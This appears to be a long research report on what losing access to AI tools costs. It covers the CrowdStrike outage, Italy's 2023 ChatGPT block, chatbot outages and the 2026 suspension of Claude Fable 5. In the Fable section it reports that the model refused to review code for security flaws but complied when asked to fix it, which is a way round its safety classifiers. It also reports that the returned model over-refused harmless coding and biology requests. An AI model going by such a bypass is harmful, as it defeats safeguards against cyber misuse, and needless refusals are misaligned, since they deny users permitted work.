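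Delta's losses alone are more than half of what Parametrix estimated for six airlines. Either the other five lost much less than Delta, or the model's estimate of the industry's losses was too low. WHDH's coverage partly supports the first explanation. It reported that Delta took much longer than its competitors to recover and that the cancellations came from problems with its crew-tracking software.

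Some of Delta's loss was a gain for another airline. A Citi analyst quoted in Fortune (2024) noted that JetBlue, which the failure had barely touched, took on some of the stranded travellers. Delta's figure does not include the time those travellers lost, except where Delta compensated them for it.

CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the company's liability should be less than $10 million, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). That figure concerns how much of the damage CrowdStrike must pay for, not how large the damage was. The two companies sued each other that October. CrowdStrike blamed Delta's IT for the slow recovery and asked the court to enforce the contract, which, according to Cybersecurity Dive, limits CrowdStrike's liability to twice the fees Delta had paid. CrowdStrike and Microsoft both said that Delta had refused their help,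 according to Flying's *Delta, CrowdStrike Spar Over July Meltdown*. Analysts at Bernstein, whose research Fortune describes, did not count outdated technology among the reasons Delta suffered more than its rivals.

In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence, computer trespass and fraud against CrowdStrike. Delta had argued that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). United Airlines' cyber insurer told a federal court that it owes the airline nothing because third parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

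### A crashed computer and an unanswered request

In the alert that explained the repair, CrowdStrike also assured customers that the company and its Falcon platform were operating normally. The service was still running, but the customers' computers had stopped, which made everything else on them unavailable, such as check-in screens and patient records.

If Falcon had switched itself off that morning instead of crashing the computers, they would have kept running without its protection. Windows has its own security software, and customers could have installed a competing product. A cautious bank might have taken some machines offline, and an attacker might have got in somewhere, but airlines could have checked in passengers as usual. In the cost formula, retained value would have been close to 1 for most of the work done on those machines, whereas the crash pushed it close to 0.

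An AI model normally runs far from the customer's own machines, so halting it is like Falcon switching itself off. When the cloud company DigitalOcean retires a model, any request to it gets the error message "404 Model not found", according to DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy*. The program that sent the request keeps running, and so does the computer it runs on.

Stopping an AI model in a distant data centre cannot crash a customer's computer as the faulty Falcon file did, but a bug in a model built into the computer's kernel presumably could. Falcon's sensor does contain AI models, although CrowdStrike says the file had nothing to do with them.

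### When the work stops anyway

A program can keep running after the error and still be useless to its owner. If its developers didn't plan for a missing model, it may stop at the step that needs one. Make, a service that links applications into automated workflows, warned its customers of this before Anthropic retired two Claude models on 15 June 2026. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* says that steps still set to one of those models "will fail when they run" until the customer chooses another. If a workflow uses a retired model to sort incoming orders before passing them to the warehouse, the orders stop moving even though the warehouse system still works.

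Some platforms delay this kind of failure. Databricks, for example, temporarily redirects requests to a similar model when a supplier gives too little notice, provided the replacement costs the same and works the same way.

Agents are harder to deal with because a halt can fall between two steps that belong together. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using other software. For example, an online shop's agent might be working through 500 returns when the model stops, after the agent has refunded a customer but before it has recorded the refund. If another agent takes over, it may pay the customer twice. Somebody has to find out how far the first agent got, which adds to the switching cost. Programmers have long protected databases from this problem by grouping changes so that either all or none take effect, but this doesn't work for actions that can't be undone,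 such as sending an email.

The risk grows with the length of the task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the company had to suspend in June 2026, is meant to work unattended for long stretches, planning in stages and delegating to other agents, according to InfoQ (2026). There seems to be no published case of a withdrawn model leaving an agent's work half done, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a firm with a few hundred mishandled refunds has little reason to announce them. A company that retires a model on schedule can let running tasks finish first, but in an emergency it may not be able to, because those tasks may be the reason for the halt.

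### What carries over to a model withdrawal

Many firms depended on one supplier in the CrowdStrike failure, and almost the same would be true if an AI model were shut down. Nearly 60% of the Fortune 500 were CrowdStrike customers, and the failure reached all six Fortune 500 airlines on the same day, which limited how far they could take each other's passengers. On 23 June 2026 a single fault disrupted Anthropic's chatbot, its coding tool and the connection that other companies' software uses, according to The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026). If a popular model disappeared, its users would all look for a replacement at once, and the replacement might slow down under the load.

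The number of people using an AI model would be a poor guide to the cost of shutting it down. Falcon crashed fewer than 1% of Windows machines, but these included machines that hospitals and airlines could not do without. Losing an AI model with a small market share could likewise be expensive if a few critical services used it for work that the rest of their operations depended on, as Delta's flights depended on crew tracking.

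Shutting down an AI model does not break computers or require repairs by hand, as the CrowdStrike failure did. An IT department can often switch a whole company to another model from one desk. Only some shutdowns come without warning, as that failure did. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, but the government order that led to the suspension of Fable 5 arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Claude Marketplaces. A withdrawal for safety reasons is more likely to resemble the Fable 5 suspension.

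The CrowdStrike losses also came from a temporary interruption. Nearly every customer had Falcon back within ten days, so the estimates don't measure the cost of doing without it permanently.

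## Losing ChatGPT: Italy's 2023 block and ordinary service outages

In the Amazon and CrowdStrike failures, people who lost an AI tool usually lost the services or computers around it as well. Chatbots have also become unavailable on their own. Italy's privacy regulator kept ChatGPT out of the country for four weeks in 2023, and faults at OpenAI and Anthropic have since disrupted their models for hours at a time while the rest of the internet kept working. Researchers have used several of these interruptions to estimate what users lost. Most of their data come from 2023, when the models were far weaker and few businesses depended on them, so the results don't show what a withdrawal would cost today.

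### What Italy blocked

ChatGPT had been on the market for only four months when the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, banned it on 31 March 2023 and announced an investigation under EU privacy law. The Garante said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train the chatbot. OpenAI cut off users in Italy and restored access on 28 April, after responding to the regulator's concerns.

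The order applied to ChatGPT, so other products that used OpenAI's models kept working. The most important of these for programmers was GitHub Copilot, a paid assistant that at the time could complete code but not hold a conversation. People could also get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country.

Researchers disagree about whether Italians could use another chatbot during the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, write that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, write that neither was available in Italy yet, because Bard reached the EU in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. The second account is probably right, since it gives a launch date for each product. If so, the block was closer to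 a shutdown of all such chatbots than to the withdrawal of one among several good ones, and each user probably lost more than they would have if they could have switched to a good alternative.

### Three studies of programmers

The best evidence on the block concerns software developers, because many of them work in public. GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, records the author and time of every change to a public project. Three studies use these records to compare how developers' activity changed in Italy and in nearby countries where ChatGPT stayed available, over the same dates. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries alike.

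*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the earliest study, came out while the block was still in force. It covers about 8,200 developers in Italy, Austria and France, and mainly measures whether a developer published a release, a packaged version of a program that other people can download. Among Italians who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the daily chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points over the first two working days of the block. The average chance was 2.4%, so Kreitmeir and Raschky reported that output had fallen by around 50%.

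That fall amounts to roughly a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day, because only about 960 of the Italians in the sample listed an organisation. It was the only statistically significant result among the eight comparisons for those two days, which also covered these developers' other coding activity and the activity of developers without an organisation. Eight independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result by chance about a third of the time, though Kreitmeir and Raschky preferred releases as a measure from the start.

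The effect had disappeared by the third working day. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that developers spent the first two days looking for a way round the block. On Monday 3 April, the first working day, Google's index of Italian searches for VPNs was 52 points above the level predicted from other EU countries. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations, rose by about 9% over the week.

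Some of the missing releases may only have been late. If developers had caught up completely over the next three working days, the chance of a release on each of those days would have been about 0.8 points above normal. It was an estimated 0.3 points below normal, with a margin of error of 0.8 points, so a full recovery within those days is unlikely. Developers could have caught up later in the month.

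Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper replaced the first one and reached a rather different result. It covers over 36,000 developers, adds Spain to the comparison, and measures whether each person did any productive coding on a given day, counting releases as only one kind of productive work. Across all Italian developers, the block made no significant difference. Among the less experienced, the chance of productive work was about 10% higher for two working days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Experienced developers' chance of closing an issue (GitHub's term for a bug report or request) on a given day fell by about 0.8 percentage points from an average of 2%, but this result was only weakly significant.

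Losing a chatbot could make beginners more productive if its answers were bad enough. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which ChatGPT got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Beginners are the least able to spot faulty code, and may have spent longer fixing it than writing their own would have taken. Kreitmeir and Raschky also consider that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. In either case, these developers would have been better off with their fallback than with the chatbot.

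*Beyond Code*, by contrast, found that Italian developers' output fell by 6.4% during the block, with a margin of error of about four points either way, and then returned to normal. Bonabi and colleagues followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, four during it and four after. They added up each person's new projects, saved changes and proposed changes, and compared the Italians with similar developers abroad. Output fell by 15.2% among novices, the quarter of developers who had joined GitHub most recently. It was still about 8.5% below its earlier level in the four weeks after ChatGPT came back, although that estimate is weaker. More experienced developers' output did not change significantly.

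| Study | Developers | Compared with | Period | Change in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | About 8,200 | Austria, France | 27 March to 11 April | Releases halved for two working days, among developers with an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before, four after | No overall change; newer users did more |
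| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 16 weeks | Output down 6.4%; novices down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues also credit ChatGPT with a 9.6% increase in knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code. This claim is harder to accept because the 9.6% compares the weeks after the block with the weeks before it, and developers had ChatGPT in both periods. During the block itself, knowledge sharing did not change significantly. The later increase may have come from developers catching up on reviews they had put off in April.

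### Why the studies disagree

The length of the study period can't be the main reason that Bonabi and colleagues disagree with Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024). Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to judge software development, which goes through repeated cycles of design, coding and testing. But their own weekly estimates show a 7.9% fall in the first week of the block, which contains the same working days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The fall was 3% or less and not significant in the next two weeks, and 7.4% in the fourth.

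The studies' results differ partly because they measure output differently. If a developer who normally saves ten changes a day saves only eight, Bonabi and colleagues count a drop in output, while Kreitmeir and Raschky still count a productive day. Counting releases can give a different result again, since a developer might write code all week and publish nothing. But Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they count actions instead, so other differences between the studies must matter too.

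The two papers define beginners differently. The 2024 paper's less experienced group is everyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, which is about half the sample and includes people with six years on the site. *Beyond Code* looks at the newest quarter of developers. The newest developers may have lost output while those slightly ahead of them gained, but *Beyond Code* found no gain in its middle group. The papers also use different comparison countries, and Easter fell on 9 April, which makes any estimate for the first week less reliable.

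*Beyond Code* studies more developers and covers the whole block, so its estimate of the average effect is probably more reliable. Whether ChatGPT helped or hindered beginners in early 2023 is still unclear.

People who evaded the block complicate all three studies. Some of the Italians in the data still had access to ChatGPT, so the measured effect is smaller than the effect of losing it. Bonabi and colleagues looked at the first week alone, assuming that few people had set up a VPN by then, and got similar results. That assumption is doubtful, because searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day. Setting up a VPN also takes time, so part of any fall in output may come from that rather than from lacking a chatbot. If OpenAI withdrew a model everywhere, a VPN would not help, and users would have to spend time finding and testing another model instead.

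GitHub Copilot was a more ordinary fallback. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written only in programming languages that Copilot fully supported, compared with 8.5% in projects written only in other languages. Bonabi and colleagues treat the two figures as similar and conclude that few developers switched to Copilot. The gap is small enough to be chance, but output did fall less where Copilot was fully supported, as one would expect if it had softened the loss for some developers.

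None of the studies could identify who used ChatGPT, so their results are averages over users and non-users. If a third of Italian developers used it and nobody else's work changed, an overall fall of 6.4% would mean an average fall of about 19% among users. Wider adoption can greatly raise the cost of losing a model, even if the model gets no better.

### A 9% fall in share prices

Investors seem to have taken the Italian block more seriously than the developers' output would justify. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that shares of Italian firms highly exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the block than those of less exposed firms.

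Four weeks without ChatGPT could hardly have reduced the firms' value by 9%. Suppose a company's shares are worth 15 times its annual profit. If it earned nothing for four weeks, it would lose about 0.5% of its value. The 9% fall makes more sense if investors were betting that Italy would restrict AI for years, or that other restrictions would follow. It could also reflect news unrelated to ChatGPT that affected the same firms. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of what the four weeks cost, though it suggests that an announcement with no end date can move share prices far more than the interruption itself would.

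### How much more programmers depend on AI now

Programmers have since moved from asking a chatbot for advice to handing whole tasks to coding agents. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a 2026 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, follows more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools. Autocomplete leads them to save 40% more code changes. The cumulative gain rises to 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work alone.

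These gains give a rough idea of what a developer would lose today. Someone who now saves 280 changes in the time it once took to save 100 would drop back to 100 without any AI, a fall of 64%, which is ten times the average fall that Bonabi and colleagues measured in Italy. If only the most autonomous agents disappeared, the developer could go back to the previous generation and save 240 changes, or 86% of the current number. If the developer could switch to another company's equally good agent, the loss might be close to zero.

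The number of saved changes also exaggerates the benefit. The same developers start only 50% more projects, so by that measure losing all AI tools would reduce their output by a third rather than two-thirds. Both calculations assume that people would return to their old productivity, which may be optimistic for anyone who is out of practice or never learned to work without an agent.

### Outages of ChatGPT and Claude

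Most people who have lost access to a chatbot lost it because of a fault at the company that runs it. Such a provider outage can affect all of the company's models at once. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic reported errors on Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other models, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). The disruption lasted 78 minutes.

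During a provider outage, users of one Claude model can't switch to another, which is normally the easiest replacement. When the company withdraws only one model, they can still switch to its other models or to anything that would have worked during the outage. An hour-long provider outage should therefore cost at least as much as losing any one of the company's models for an hour, if users are equally prepared for both.

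Some faults do affect only one model. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) describes one that lasted about an hour on 2 March 2026. Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026) reports that a network fault later that month disrupted both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that Anthropic had to move the work to healthy equipment.

One of ChatGPT's longest disruptions began late on 9 June 2025, California time. OpenAI traced it to a routine update of its servers' operating system. The update restarted the program that manages network connections, which then conflicted with another of OpenAI's programs and deleted the servers' routes to the rest of the network. This left the servers running but unreachable. OpenAI had no quick way to reconnect them and had to reinstall their software. It restored the connection for outside developers after 13 hours and everything else after more than 15.

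ChatGPT was never completely down, however. About 5% of requests failed in the first two hours, and about 35% failed at the worst point, between 2 am and 8 am in California. Even if 35% had failed for all 15 hours, with requests arriving evenly, the loss would equal a complete outage of less than five and a half hours. Many users needed only to try again, and The Express Tribune reported that some could get in on and off during the day. Multiplying 15 hours by the value of an hour of ChatGPT would therefore overstate the damage several times over.

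The Claude outages of 2 and 3 March 2026 stopped people at a different point, because the models were running but many users could not reach them. The monitoring site IsDown, in *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026), records about four hours of errors, mainly on the Claude website and in logging in and out, with some trouble for outside software. A few hours later, a second fault disrupted the website, the developer console and the coding tool Claude Code for about seven hours, according to IsDown. Anthropic's *Elevated errors in claude.ai, cowork, platform, claude code* (2026) does not list the connection that other companies' software uses among the affected services. If that list is complete, an online shop's help desk could have kept using Claude to answer customers while Claude's own website was failing.

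Developers who lost Claude Code complained on Reddit and Discord, and one talked of writing code "like a caveman". According to Briefly's *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI*, many found that they could no longer code efficiently and did other work instead. Developers who write documentation during an outage of a few hours and code later that week may lose very little overall. This would not work for a month, because they would run out of other work.

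There is little evidence for larger claims about these outages. After a brief Claude failure on 24 February 2026, a startup founder spoke of a 90% drop in productivity in Silicon Valley (NDTV, *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*), but nobody measured it. By the estimate above, even a developer who lost every AI tool would lose about 64% of saved changes, and most people in Silicon Valley are not developers working only with Claude.

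Counts of user complaints are firmer but do not measure losses either, because a report counts the same whether the user lost a day's work or was barely affected. Claude drew 314,996 reports on the outage-tracking site Downdetector in the first three months of 2026, after almost none a year earlier, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. More people were using Claude, and it also failed more visibly. Reports about ChatGPT peaked at about 68,000 on 2 December 2025.

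### Trading during ChatGPT outages

Outages are better evidence than the Italian block in one respect, because users cannot get around them with a VPN. They also begin at irregular times, so researchers can compare the affected hours with ordinary ones. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used outages to test whether investors in American shares relied on ChatGPT. They identified eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, and checked the news to make sure no other service had failed at the same time.

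Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level during ChatGPT outages. Chong says in *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university, that the decline began only about 30 minutes into an outage. This suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information and not to place orders, since orders placed through it would have stopped at once. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news and for those whose shareholders included many institutions that trade often.

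Ten per cent is a surprisingly large effect for a chatbot less than a year old, especially since automated programs that didn't need ChatGPT already did much of the trading. Eight outages averaging two hours also provide only about 16 hours of data. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) also found a drop, though a smaller one: trading volume among private investors fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages. The result held after excluding days with company news, days with major economic announcements, and outages shorter than 30 minutes.

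Chong compares the 10% with earlier research on power cuts. When a cut affected 0.5% of American electricity customers, share turnover fell by 3% to 7% on the first full day. Those cuts affected only one customer in 200, while a ChatGPT outage could affect all of its users at once, so the comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT matters more to traders than electricity.

A fall in trading is also not the same as a loss. An investor who waits for ChatGPT to come back may make the same trade that afternoon at nearly the same price. If one investor misses a profitable trade, whoever would have been on the other side may be better off. Cheng and colleagues found signs that there were fewer well-informed trades during the outages, and that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run. Society might therefore lose something if such tools disappeared for good, but the drop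 in trading volume over two hours does not measure that loss.

### Four days without language models

Records of code and trades show how much people did, but not how they coped without ChatGPT. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users in South Korea to give up all language models for four consecutive working days and keep a diary. They recruited 11 people and excluded one who did not follow the rules. The other ten wrote 200 diary entries, at least five a day each, and then gave interviews of about an hour. Participants who found it hard to abstain could install a browser extension that blocked the services.

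Nearly everything took longer than the participants expected. An English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime because finding materials was slow. Others accepted lower standards. One graduate student, who normally had ChatGPT correct her English before she wrote to her professor, decided during the study that her English did not have to be perfect. She also put off some tasks until the four days were over. In the cost formula, the overtime and the postponed tasks are losses that people make up later by giving up some free time, and the unpolished emails are a small loss of retained value.

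Participants had come to avoid asking other people for help because they expected to be a nuisance. When they had to ask, some found colleagues more helpful than a chatbot. Several also said they understood their work better without AI and felt more strongly that it was their own.

A few users had little ability to code without a chatbot. One junior programmer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug", and blamed his habit of copying code to and from a chatbot without understanding it. An undergraduate said she had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. A long interruption would hurt these two much more than the earlier averages suggest, at least until they learned the missing skills.

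The study is too small to quantify any of this, and Oh and colleagues did not try to measure output. Six of the ten participants were students. The others were a DJ, a content creator, a private English teacher and the junior programmer, so hardly anyone had an employer or clients waiting for a system to come back. They had volunteered, received about $48, and knew they would regain access to the models on the fifth day, so they could reasonably leave work until then.

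They also gave up every language model at once. One participant usually switched from ChatGPT to Grok, a rival chatbot, when she wanted a second opinion, and she could have kept doing so if only a single model had been withdrawn. In that respect the diaries exaggerate the inconvenience of losing one model. But people who needed AI most that week had good reason to stay out of the study. The undergraduate said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due.

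## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both off for everyone, and Fable stayed off until 1 July. Every other Claude model, rival companies' models and cloud services kept running. The suspension is therefore the closest real case to withdrawing a single powerful model, although both models had been released only three days earlier.

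### From release to return

Anthropic had offered an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, since April. It was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to organisations that defend or maintain critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June the company released a successor in two versions. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was the same model with much stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it.

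Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic's next most capable model, Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Researchers at Amazon found a way around part of this screening. According to Forrester's *Total Recall*, Fable refused to review some code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it. Amazon's report set off a scramble inside the White House, as Axios (2026) describes it, and the order followed.

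The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans as well. Forrester points out that Anthropic would not have needed to suspend all access if it had had such a check. Part of the cost therefore came from Anthropic's inability to block only the people the order covered.

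Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time. That evening the programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, and at 9:59 pm it got an error instead of a reply. Customers had no official warning before the order and lost access to Fable less than five hours after it.

On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's services the next day and to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds soon afterwards. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

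Fable was slightly less useful after it returned than before the suspension. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained of more restricted coding and refusals on basic biology questions. For these users, part of the loss continued after the suspension ended.

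### What kept running

Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order did not affect its other models. Companies could still use Opus 4.8, Sonnet and Haiku, as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Chinese models such as Kimi K2.7. But most could not replace Fable with OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, because OpenAI limited its first release to vetted partners at the government's request.

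An online shop that had just moved its AI help desk to Fable still had its website, its phones and the older model it had used the previous week. But the switch back to that model was not always automatic. Before the suspension, Fable automatically passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notified the user, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic. Once Fable was off, Willison's script received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8. A person can make that change in a minute, but an unattended workflow may stop.

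Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) advised companies not to rely on automatic fallback. A replacement may give worse answers, refuse different requests or use tools differently, and the people responsible for the work may not notice an automatic switch. Gartner recommended choosing a replacement for each job and pausing any job that a weaker model could not do well enough. A paused job has no retained value until it resumes, but the pause may still be less harmful than a month of unnoticed mistakes.

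### Going back to Opus 4.8

Opus 4.8 was clearly weaker than Fable 5 at difficult programming. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of demanding software-engineering tasks, Fable 5 scored 80.3%, Opus 4.8 69.2% and GPT-5.5 58.6%, according to Value the Markets' *The Financial Implications of Benchmarking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Opus solved 86% as many tasks as Fable, and GPT-5.5 73% as many.

The difference looks smaller on broader tests. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis put Fable only four points ahead of Opus 4.8 on its general index. Anthropic said at the launch that Fable's lead grew as tasks became longer and more complex. In a card game that takes many steps to finish, Fable reached the final act three times as often. Someone who used Fable to tidy up emails would hardly have noticed the change to Opus, but it might have made a big difference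 to a user who had set Fable to work on a large program for a day.

Opus was also half the price. Fable cost $10 per million tokens (words or parts of words) that a customer sent and $50 per million that it produced. Suppose a firm would have spent $1,000 on Fable for work worth $5,000, a net benefit of $4,000. If Opus does 86% of that work with the same number of tokens, the firm gets $4,300 of value for $500, a net benefit of $3,800, so losing Fable costs it $200.

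If the work were worth only $3,000, the firm would be $80 better off with Opus. The two models break even when the work is worth about 3.6 times the Fable bill. This calculation counts a failed task as worth nothing, which overstates the value of using Opus if someone has to repair its mistakes. It also leaves out Anthropic's claim that Fable needs fewer tokens than earlier models for the same job, which would narrow the difference in cost.

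Customers' behaviour after Fable came back suggests that many did prefer the cheaper model. The payments company Ramp tracks AI spending by 70,000 businesses. In July, 28.0% of their spending on Anthropic's models went to Opus 4.8 and 8.0% to Fable 5 (figures reproduced in Willison, 2026). Fable's share levelled off at about 11% in August. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that analysts and investors attribute Fable's low share mainly to its price and to older models being good enough for most business work.

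Those figures come from after the suspension, so they may understate what customers would have lost in June. The returned model had stricter safeguards, and some buyers may have avoided a product that the government had already switched off once. Some companies also had a reason to avoid Fable before the order. Anthropic keeps all data sent to Fable for 30 days to detect misuse, and many companies don't allow this. Anthropic announced the retention rules on launch day, although Hammond's article attributes them to the Trump administration. Because of these rules, Microsoft had removed Fable from the list of models its own staff could choose in Copilot by 10 June, two days before the suspension, according to InfoQ.

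If anything, Ramp's figures probably overstate Fable's popularity. Kharazian notes in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that the businesses in Ramp's sample of Fable users lean towards technology, so adoption is likely to be lower elsewhere.

### Work with no equal substitute

An average difference of 14% could mean that every task goes slightly worse, or that most tasks go just as well and a few become impossible. For users in the second case, Opus 4.8 can't serve as a substitute on the tasks that matter most. Gartner told companies to identify any process that had depended on frontier-level ability, because such a process might "fail back" to human staff instead of to another model.

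Stripe, a payments company that tested Fable before its release, described one such job, in which the model updated code throughout a 50-million-line program in one day. Stripe estimated that a whole team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand.

Suppose another company had planned to start a similar project on Monday 15 June, and Opus could not do it. The company could have assigned a team and finished in mid-August, or waited until 1 July and finished on 2 July. Waiting would have been far cheaper than assigning a team, provided that nothing else depended on the project.

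But on 15 June nobody knew that Fable would be back in two weeks. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) put the most likely return around 22 July, with a one in ten chance that it would come after January 2027. A cautious manager might have started the manual project and abandoned it half done when the model returned. If the government had set an end date at the start, companies could have avoided this wasted work even with a suspension of the same length.

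Scientific work is harder to value. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. An 18-day delay in promising drug research could matter to patients years later, although no one could put a figure on it now. Few biologists outside Anthropic had anything to lose yet, because Fable passed most biology questions to Opus and Anthropic had not opened its planned special-access programme for them.

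### Security teams

Fable 5's users lost little help with security work, because its classifiers already sent most security requests to Opus 4.8. Organisations with access to Mythos 5 lost more, because it answered those requests itself. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that companies had used Mythos to look for vulnerabilities and test their defences. In her view, the restriction gave them less time to prepare before attackers made full use of similar AI. She also warned that rules based on nationality can split security teams, which often employ people from many countries.

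On 14 June more than a hundred security and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the group, according to SC Media. The executives complained in an open letter that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". But they also said that other models could find the same bugs and write working exploits for them, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

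If other models had been just as good, the defenders would have lost almost nothing. The signatories' two claims are compatible only if they apply to different flaws, and Anthropic's tests suggest that they do. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report relatively simple. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify them, and even Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. A team using Opus during the suspension would have kept finding flaws like these, but might have missed some that only Mythos could find.

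Most flaws that a team missed in June were still there to find in July, so the delay did little harm unless an attacker exploited one first. In that case, the damage from a single flaw could exceed all other losses from the suspension. No one has reported such an attack, but a victim would have trouble proving that Mythos would have found the flaw in time.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

The most detailed data on where users went come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) adds up the tokens developers sent to each company's models in June.

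| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points after the launch week. According to the analysis, the Chinese company Z.ai took most of this, since its GLM models gained more than any others, and the suspension gave GLM a position it would not otherwise have had.

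Z.ai announced a much better model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June and released it for anyone to download the next day. It cost a tenth as much as Fable. A cheap new model with good reviews would have drawn traffic from its rivals in any month, and the weekly shares can't separate its effect from that of Fable's absence.

The daily figures suggest that the new model was the main cause. If developers had rushed to GLM because they could not use Fable, GLM traffic should have risen on Monday 15 June, the first working day of the suspension. Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, handled about 50 billion tokens that day, less than its usual 63 billion. Its traffic jumped to 231 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. That release came four days after the ban, not one day after as the analysis states, and there was no sign of a switch on three of those days.

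Companies that faced no government order also lost market share. Between the launch week and the last week of June, MiniMax's share fell by 4.3 percentage points, more than Anthropic's. DeepSeek's fell by 2.4 points and Google's by 1.4. GLM's gain was smaller than the table suggests. The analysis lists GLM at 0% in early June, but its 63 billion tokens a day would have been nearly 2% of the market.

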